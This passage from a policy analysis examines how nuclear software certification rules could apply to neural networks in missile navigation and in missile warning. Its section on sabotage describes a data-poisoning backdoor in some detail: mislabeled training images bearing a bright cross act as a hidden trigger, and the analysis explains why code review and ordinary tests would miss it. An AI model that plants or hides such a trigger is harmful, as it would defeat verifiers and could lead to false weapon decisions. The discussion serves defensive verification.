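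A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need 4.7 million trials to support the same claim of one in a million. Retraining the network to correct the failure produces a different network, so the count starts again from zero.

The number of trials the missile needs depends on the signal. The hardware criteria require the chance of a false navigation validation signal to be below 1 in 1,000 per missile, so about 3,000 trials without a false signal might be enough. A network that could cause an inadvertent prearm signal would have to meet the limit of one in a million.

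The limits also apply to the weapon system as a whole, which can reduce how reliable the network itself must be. Suppose the other navigation equipment puts the missile off course on 1 flight in 100. The system would then just reach the limit if the network wrongly confirmed the position on 1 in 10 of those flights, and about 30 off-course trials without a failure would support that figure. But multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if whatever sent the missile off course does not also make the network more likely to fail, and jamming could do both.

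Collecting three million independent images is much harder than processing them, which would take 50 minutes at 1,000 images a second. A radar that takes ten images a second would collect three million in about 83 hours of flying, but consecutive images show almost the same ground in the same weather. If the network mistakes wet sand for a lake, it may repeat the error for several minutes. If the 83 hours came from 40 flights and each flight counted as one trial, the limit would be about 7 percent. The right number of trials is somewhere between 40 and three million, and testers would find it hard to determine. Simulated images aren't independent either, because they all share the simulator's errors.

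The images must also accurately represent operations, as the Department of the Air Force requires of data for NSCCA and NSATE. This includes the environments in the weapon's Stockpile-to-Target Sequence, which describes the conditions the weapon may encounter between storage and its target. In a nuclear war these could include burning cities and heavy jamming, which testers cannot photograph in advance. An enemy would also look for conditions that fool the network, and the failure rate measured on ordinary flights puts no upper limit on how often the enemy would succeed.

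### Sabotage through the training data

NSCCA teams must look for sabotage, and a saboteur could attack a network without touching its code. Suppose the developer trains the missile's network on 500,000 pairs of radar images and maps. An attacker adds 500 pairs that do not match, labels them as matches, and puts a small bright cross in the corner of each added radar image. The training program reduces its errors on these examples by adjusting the weights until the network answers "match" whenever it sees the cross, but the network behaves normally on every other image. An enemy who later arranged reflectors on the ground in that shape could make a missile confirm a false position.

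In ordinary software, a hidden instruction with the same effect would be somewhere in the code, where a reviewer might find it. In the learned component, no line of code refers to the cross, and its effect may be spread over thousands of weights. The bit-for-bit comparison would not detect the problem, because the delivered file would match the one the verifiers examined. Ordinary tests would also miss it unless a test image happened to contain the cross.

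Verifiers can search for a trigger directly by using a computer to look for a small pattern that turns many wrong images into matches. This search has a fair chance of finding a fixed cross but is less likely to find a trigger that looks natural, such as a particular arrangement of roads and snow.

The verification competition offers some indirect evidence that such a search can fail. One of its benchmarks contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find with projected gradient descent, a standard search that repeatedly changes an input in the direction that most favors a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues note that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a tool that reported a proof probably had a bug. The designers hid the counterexamples to test verification tools, but a saboteur could also want to hide them from a search. A sound proof can rule out a trigger only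 within the inputs it covers, and the cross would be outside any small region around a normal image.

Checking the training data is therefore at least as important as checking the network. The manual does not mention training data, but verifiers could request them under paragraph 4.4.3, which requires the program office to supply "all data required to verify" that the software complies. The developer must keep source code, products and tools in a system that records who made each change, and a program office could extend this requirement to the training images. The verifiers could then check a sample of the labels against maps from another source.

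The verifiers could also train a second network on data they had collected themselves. Its weights would differ from those of the developer's network, so they would have to compare the two networks' answers and investigate the disagreements. A trigger planted in the developer's data would not carry over to the second network, but the verifiers would notice it only if they tested the networks on images that contained it.

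### Learning in service and retraining

Some learned components keep adjusting their weights while in use. The Department of the Air Force bans software that can modify its own "instructions", but a literal reader could argue that the ban does not cover this kind of learning, because weights are data rather than instructions.

This argument is unlikely to succeed. The weights are software under the manual, and units may field only the certified configuration. A missile whose weights changed during its first flight would no longer match the certified version. Constants must also be in memory that the program cannot write to, so learning would be ruled out if the Safety Center treated the weights as constants.

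Some flash memory devices move data from place to place to avoid wearing out any one part, a technique called wear-leveling. The department's manual generally forbids this for stored data that can directly affect software involved in Critical Signals, because the changing addresses reduce confidence in the verification. It would be strange to let the values of such data change when even moving them is generally forbidden.

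Retraining on the ground is permissible, but it produces a new release. The developer must put every change through the same complete testing process as the original code, and the verifiers must again analyze everything that interfaces with the network. The usual ways of saving effort, such as starting a review with the edited lines of code, would not help much. Retraining on a few hundred new images may change nearly all the weights slightly, and reviewers cannot tell from a list of a million small differences how the missile's behavior has changed.

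The exception for updates to the numerical limits of a test does not fit retraining either, because a million weights do much more than set limits. A program office should therefore plan to retrain rarely, and only when the improvement justifies another NSCCA.

### What aviation standards may add

Civil aviation has the same problem and is closer to a standard for it. EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly preparing one for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

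*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a processor design for neural networks, explains that the standard follows a W-shaped development process. In the first half, developers design and validate the model. In the second, they implement and verify it on the actual hardware. The standard builds on DO-178C and DO-254, the existing guidelines for aircraft software and electronics. Regulators are expected to accept it as a way to show compliance with future European rules on machine learning in aircraft.

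A nuclear program could borrow a good deal from this standard. Separating the two halves would help verifiers determine whether an error came from the training or from moving the network onto the missile's processor. The paper says certification requires, among other things, predictability, traceability and proof that the translated program keeps its meaning, and Manual 91-119 has similar aims. But meeting the standard would not by itself satisfy the manual. The Safety Center would have to accept the standard, and the program would still need NSCCA's search for sabotage and unauthorized functions.

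Some aviation proposals are also deliberately narrow in scope. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) covers, as its title indicates, only functions whose failure would have minor consequences. A component that helps arm a nuclear warhead is among the most critical.

### Code written by AI and AI tools for verifiers

A developer can also use AI to write ordinary code. Suppose an AI coding tool writes the C program that withdraws a prearm signal, and the developer then freezes the program. The weapon contains code that people can read, not a neural network. The Department of the Air Force applied its requirements to "all source code, even auto-generated code", and required that verifiers be able to understand and audit it. AI-written code can therefore pass if it meets the same criteria as a programmer's.

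The rules on tools apply less clearly to AI coding tools. The blind-purchase rule for compilers covers only tools that turn source code into machine code, whereas an AI coding tool produces the source code. Under a more general clause, any tool used with nuclear software should be mature and come from a reputable source, and the Safety Center may disqualify a tool because of a known threat. A developer who described a weapon's functions to an outside AI service would reveal what a blind purchase is meant to conceal, so running the model on the program's own secure computers would be safer.

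Verifiers can use AI too, and there is evidence that it can produce capable tools. A Stony Brook University team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create a neural network verifier in two months. Ladner and colleagues ranked it second of 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The manual does not require certification for test software, but a two-month-old program would be hard to qualify as mature.

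How much this matters depends on what the verifiers use the tool for. If it reports a fault, they can check the report by running the missile's software on the same input, so even an untrustworthy tool is useful for finding faults. A report that no faults exist is much harder to check. Some researchers are working on verification tools that write out each proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it, and Kaulen and colleagues named this as a long-term goal for the competition. NSCCA teams could rely on AI-written tools more safely with such proofs.

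AI also creates a gap in the rules on independence. The developer and the verifiers must belong to different companies, but the manual does not forbid them to use the same AI model. A model that both wrote and reviewed the code might miss the same error twice. The Safety Center could address this when it approves the verification organization, for example by requiring a different model or a human review of the critical functions.

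### Routes that remain open

The first option for the missile's developer is a deviation. The Department of the Air Force advises program offices to obtain one even if they are unsure whether they can comply. The missile would need deviations for at least the four requirements it cannot meet, and the risk assessment for any substitute measure would need a failure probability for the network. The developer would therefore still have to collect thousands of independent trials. A deviation is more realistic for a small network with a few inputs and a loose limit than for one that could affect a prearm signal.

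A second option is to put a simple, verifiable program between the network and the signal. The missile's monitor would have to check the network's answer, because the manual's small "keep alive" device would detect a frozen processor but not a wrong answer.

The exemption from NSATE for independent navigation sources allows such a design. The developer could redesign the network to estimate the missile's position from the radar image. A short conventional program would compare this estimate with the position from the inertial system, which tracks the missile's own movements, and withhold confirmation if the two were more than 200 meters apart. Verifiers could prove that the program always withholds confirmation in that case, whatever the network's output. The program would most likely need NSCCA.

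Most of the clauses in the table might then not apply to the network itself, because the design and coding rules cover only software that undergoes NSCCA or NSATE. The network would have to run in a separate memory partition, and the program office would have to document its reasoning. The Safety Center could still decide that a learned source needs more scrutiny.

This protection depends on the two sources failing independently. If the inertial system drifted 5 kilometers off course and the network made the same error, the monitor would accept the false position. The developer should therefore not give the network the inertial estimate as an input, since the network could learn to copy it. Even with independent sources, a monitor catches only errors that a simple rule can recognize.

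A network could also be used only to block a launch or release. Navigation information with that sole function may not need NSATE either, provided that navigation validation does not use it. A faulty network in this role could not cause an unauthorized release, but it might prevent an authorized one, which would also be a surety failure.

The last route is to keep the network out of the weapon and have a person act on its output. For example, it could help planners on the ground choose landmarks and target coordinates for a bomber's mission. An operator would then enter the data into the weapon system, and the network would be exempt from design certification as aircraft mission planning software. This route requires the least evidence about the network but relies most on the operator. The planners would need the original image and map, and enough time to compare them, to catch a bad suggestion.

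## What the nuclear software rules could contribute to missile warning

An authority such as the Space Force could choose to hold missile warning software to the nuclear weapon criteria, even though they most likely don't apply to it. Most of the working practices would carry over with some changes. The main difficulty is that the criteria are based on the assumption that a weapon is safest when nothing happens.

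### Why silence is not safe

The Department of the Air Force generally treats a signal that never reaches a weapon as a reliability problem, so designers can have weapon software respond to almost any serious fault by stopping the signals and returning to a safe state. Warning software has no such state, because crews may miss an attack if it gives no alarm, and any alarm it does give may be false.

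In an example with invented numbers, infrared satellites detect 10,000 harmless heat sources a year, such as fires and glints, and 200 real launches, nearly all of them tests and space missions. A program gives each detection a score from 0 to 1 and reports a launch if the score exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Harmless sources reported | False alarms a year | Launches missed | Missed launches a year |
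|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 500 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 (one every five years) |
| 0.9 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 (one every five years) | 1 in 20 | 10 |

The higher threshold eliminates 99 percent of the false alarms but misses 50 times as many launches. If it were safe for the program to give no warning, the best threshold would be one that no score could reach. The program would then never raise a false alarm, but it would miss all 200 launches.

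Missing 1 launch in 20 may be tolerable in a large attack if the misses are independent, because the program would still report about 95 of 100 missiles. But if the program fails to recognize a new missile with a dim motor, and the enemy fires only that type, the program could miss every launch.

Someone therefore has to decide how many missed launches to accept in order to avoid a false alarm. One argument for the higher threshold is that a false alarm might start a nuclear war, whereas the United States could probably retaliate even after an attack it failed to detect. Submarines at sea are generally considered the most survivable nuclear forces, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. But an undetected attack could kill the President and destroy the bombers on the ground. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance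 at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that the fear of missing a fast, stealthy strike may push governments toward more automation. The four surety standards don't help with this decision because they don't mention missed attacks.

The rules on faults would also need to change. If warning software stopped all its messages after an unrecoverable fault, as weapon software must, an enemy could cut off the crews' warnings by causing one. The software should instead keep passing on the sensor readings and mark its own assessment as unreliable, so that the crews can turn to other sources. This is the closest option to a safe state, but still not very safe, because losing a sensor during a crisis can look like the start of an attack.

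Timing also matters more in missile warning. Every attack report is urgent, so the strict deadlines for Safing Commands would have to apply all the way from the satellite to the command post.

### Which practices carry over

Independent verification would also suit missile warning software. The public accounts of SBIRS describe trials and operational tests, but not an independent team that examined the source code. A team modeled on NSCCA would examine the code with its own tools. The most important tool is a simulator, which the verifiers should build themselves so that they don't repeat the errors in the developer's, although they may have to rely on the same intelligence about foreign missiles.

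The rules on configuration control would need few changes to apply to missile warning. The Department of the Air Force requires cryptographic checks at start-up to ensure that the weapon system runs only trusted programs. Its guidelines also call for software to keep track of the weapon system's state and allow only permitted changes to it. A warning system could use a similar rule to keep exercise data off live displays, which would address the cause of the 1979 false alarm.

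However, the exemption for updates that change only a test's numerical limits should not apply to missile warning. In the example above, raising the alarm threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 increases missed launches from one every five years to ten a year. The threshold should therefore be part of the certified configuration. Commanders who want to adjust it in a crisis could choose from a few settings that the verifiers have already tested.

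The department also discourages program offices from submitting releases with known safety problems and promising to fix them later. SBIRS was certified while several of the testers' recommendations were still open. Under this rule, someone would have had to decide whether any of them concerned safety.

Analysts searching for sabotage would look for hidden ways to create a false report or suppress a true one. Suppression is harder to notice because the software normally reports nothing. Analysts would also need to check the training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* lists manipulated early warning and poor synthetic data among the possible causes of a nuclear war. Because analysts cannot trace a neural network's behavior line by line, their search would be weaker than it is for ordinary code.

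Automatic regression tests may suit warning software even better than weapon software, because the satellites collect new test data every day. Developers could run each new version on every recorded launch, harmless heat source and past false alarm, and the verifiers could investigate any event for which the old and new versions gave different results. The verifiers should withhold some recordings, though, so that developers can't tune the software to them.

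Even a large library of recordings cannot rule out false alarms. Ten years of data in the example would include 100,000 harmless sources. If a new version reported none of them, the testers could say with 95 percent confidence that it would report fewer than 3 in 100,000. That rate would still allow a false alarm about every three years. The calculation also assumes that the recordings are independent.

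The rule on one-way data flow needs the most redesign, because warning software depends on a constant supply of outside data. The rule would still be useful for the software's outputs. Displays and planning tools could receive warning reports, and a test system could receive a copy of the live data, without being able to send anything back. Separate one-way links could carry sensor readings directly to the command posts, so that crews could compare them with the processed reports.

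An exemption from NSATE like the one for independent navigation sources would be risky for missile warning, because the satellites may be the only source of data in the first minutes of an attack. The infrared software therefore needs thorough verification even if the program that combines infrared and radar data receives NSCCA.

Operators of weapon systems must receive notice of faults that could affect a Critical Signal or the system's information about its own state, and of what the software is doing about them. This rule transfers easily to missile warning, where the notice should accompany the report to every command post. For example, a report of 12 missiles could include a notice that one satellite is out of service and that no radar can see the area yet. But when a neural network mistakes a fire for a launch, there is no fault to trigger a notice. Labeling reports to which a learned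 component contributed would at least prompt the crew to look for other evidence. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants a similar disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options.

### Defining a critical warning message

Unlike a Critical Signal, which starts with human intent, a missile warning starts when heat reaches a satellite's sensor, and no one authorizes it. The authority would therefore need a new term, perhaps "critical warning message". It could cover any message that reports an attack, changes an attack's reported size or confidence, or withdraws an earlier report, if that message alone could lead officers to call a threat assessment conference. Each message would have to be traceable to sensor readings that the receiver could check.

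The Department of the Air Force could then apply its usual test of whether a component can affect the message. The classifier, the fusion program and the program that writes the message would all count as critical because they interpret data.

The rules on data codes could be applied to missile warning unchanged. In the usual digital codes, the numerals 0 and 2 differ by only one bit, and the faulty chip of 1980 turned one into the other. If the codes had differed by at least three bits, the error would have been much less likely to go unnoticed.

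Messages that withdraw an alarm resemble Safing Commands because both can prevent a launch, but an enemy could forge a withdrawal to hide a real attack. Withdrawing an alarm should therefore require as much evidence as raising one.

The boundary is also open to dispute. Shanahan points out that the Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that many other systems can influence them. For example, several days before any alarm, an intelligence summary written with a language model could lead leaders to expect an attack. The summary wouldn't trigger a conference by itself, so the definition above would exclude it. A definition broad enough to include it would cover more software than anyone could examine as thoroughly as NSCCA requires. The narrower definition is more practical, but it leaves out much of what worries Shanahan.

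### Proposals for safety standards

Several researchers and former officials have proposed safety standards for AI in nuclear command, though they generally want new standards rather than an extension of the Air Force's criteria. In the most precise proposal, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) call for nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year.

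Saltini and Pan take the idea from civil nuclear power. American regulators originally relied on lists of required safety features, but in 1975 they began to estimate the probability of accidents. By 1986 their benchmark was fewer than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan prefer this approach because a limit on the outcome can apply to any technology. The regulators compare it to requiring that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, without specifying whether a rip cord or an automatic device opens it.

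Analysts would estimate the risk by drawing an event tree. It might start with a model producing false threat data, then branch on whether other systems correct the data and whether operators check the source. If every safeguard fails, the data could lead to a recommendation to strike.

The limit would be demanding at either of the invented thresholds. At the higher one, with 0.2 false alarms a year, the remaining safeguards could fail together no more than once in 2 million false alarms, and at the lower one, with 20 a year, no more than once in 200 million. If the higher threshold were in use and the radars failed to contradict 1 false alarm in 1,000, the crews, commanders and President could wrongly act on no more than 1 in 2,000 of the false alarms that got past the radars.

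No one can measure that last figure. The United States has gone about 60 years without launching on a false alarm, but from this record alone we can conclude only that the chance of such a launch is probably below about 1 in 20 a year. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organizational factors poorly and that the risk may prove impossible to quantify. They argue that trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

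Other proposals cover how to assess a system before approving it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, who knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for AI in this field. The report recommends creating both and comparing each use of AI with alternatives, such as a change in doctrine that would give the President more time. This comparison would add to the Air Force's software criteria, which do not cover whether a program is the best way to achieve its purpose.

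A June 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, proposes a standard risk assessment. Strategic Command, the NNSA, the research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write it, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council. The assessment would include simulated attacks on the AI and tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The operator tests would be especially useful for missile warning, where the result depends on how people respond to a report.

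Su and colleagues, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, propose AI safety and security standards covering the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons. They argue that regulators can impose stricter requirements even on classified systems, and they suggest the European Union's AI Act as a model because its obligations increase with risk. They also suggest a shutdown mechanism as a fail-safe. Shutting down warning software would be safe only if older software or another sensor could take over immediately.

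*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls for independent audits, continuous monitoring and the highest standards of verification. Hays, a former Pentagon space policy adviser, is not the Hayes who analyzed Strategic Command's warning instruction. One of his ideas is to build three independent AI systems, use one every day, and keep the other two isolated to check its recommendations during a high alert.

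If three models used the lower threshold and made independent errors, requiring two of them to agree would reduce false alarms from 20 a year to about one every eight years and make missed launches extremely rare. But if 1 in 20 of the false alarms came from an error that all three shared, perhaps because they were trained on the same recordings, the models would still agree on about one false alarm a year.

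The two Federation of American Scientists papers differ on how risky it is to use AI in early warning. Participants at the workshop considered it a low-stakes use of "classic AI", meaning software that follows programmed rules to combine data. In the memo, early warning is among the uses with significantly higher stakes, partly because generative models can produce convincing but false information. These assessments differ partly because they concern different kinds of AI. Hays instead ranks uses by function, rating the monitoring of warning sensors' condition as low risk and automated threat assessment by an opaque model as high risk.

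### Objections and replies

A verification team for missile warning would cost about $300 million over 30 years at the rate the Air Force has paid for the Minuteman III. That is less than 0.02 percent of the $1.7 trillion that the Federation of American Scientists memo gives as the minimum cost of nuclear modernization over the same period. The real cost would probably be higher, because warning involves more software and because developers would have to fix the errors the verifiers found.

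Slower updates are a more serious problem. If certification delays an update to a bomber's weapon software, the Air Force can keep using the old version. But certified warning software becomes more dangerous the longer it remains in use after an enemy introduces a missile it doesn't recognize. Saltini and Pan also argue that AI is developing too quickly for fixed safety features to keep up with new ways of failing.

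One solution is to run the new version alongside the certified one, as the Air Force did with its SBIRS ground software in 2016. Crews could see the new version's reports, labeled as provisional. This would shorten the period in which a new missile could go undetected, but a provisional report could still influence a frightened crew. The authority would need to test how crews respond before relying on the label.

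A certificate could also make people trust a system too much. Shanahan worries that AI will create "false confidence" in the information that leaders receive. In a fictional scenario from the European Leadership Network, a London research organization, an American model trained on synthetic data has correctly detected every previous test launch. In 2029, during a war over Taiwan, it reports a barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines, and the operator has little time to verify the report. The model's record shows that it recognizes test launches, but not how often it would falsely report a barrage.

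The certifier could reduce this danger by listing the conditions the testers did not cover, such as a large attack, and showing them on the operator's display. Refusing to certify the software would not necessarily make people more careful, because they may trust it anyway if it has worked every day for years.

The last objection is that human judgment and two types of sensor are the real safeguards. Officers quoted by TWZ emphasize that people will remain in or on the loop. Their view has some historical support. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

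But people do not always catch the machine's mistakes. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop cited considerable research showing that people follow machine instructions even when they have obvious reasons not to. They also worried that operators would lose skills they no longer used. Hays argues that human oversight often fails under time pressure, and that faster automated processing could lead people to act before other sensors have confirmed a report. He compares this danger to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

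Radar, the second type of sensor, also takes time to detect an attack, and a program that handles both satellite and radar data can corrupt both. Verification could make both safeguards more dependable by checking that crews receive sensor data that has not passed through the same software as the warning. An authority that could certify only part of the warning system should start with the links that carry this data directly to crews and the program that combines the satellite and radar data.
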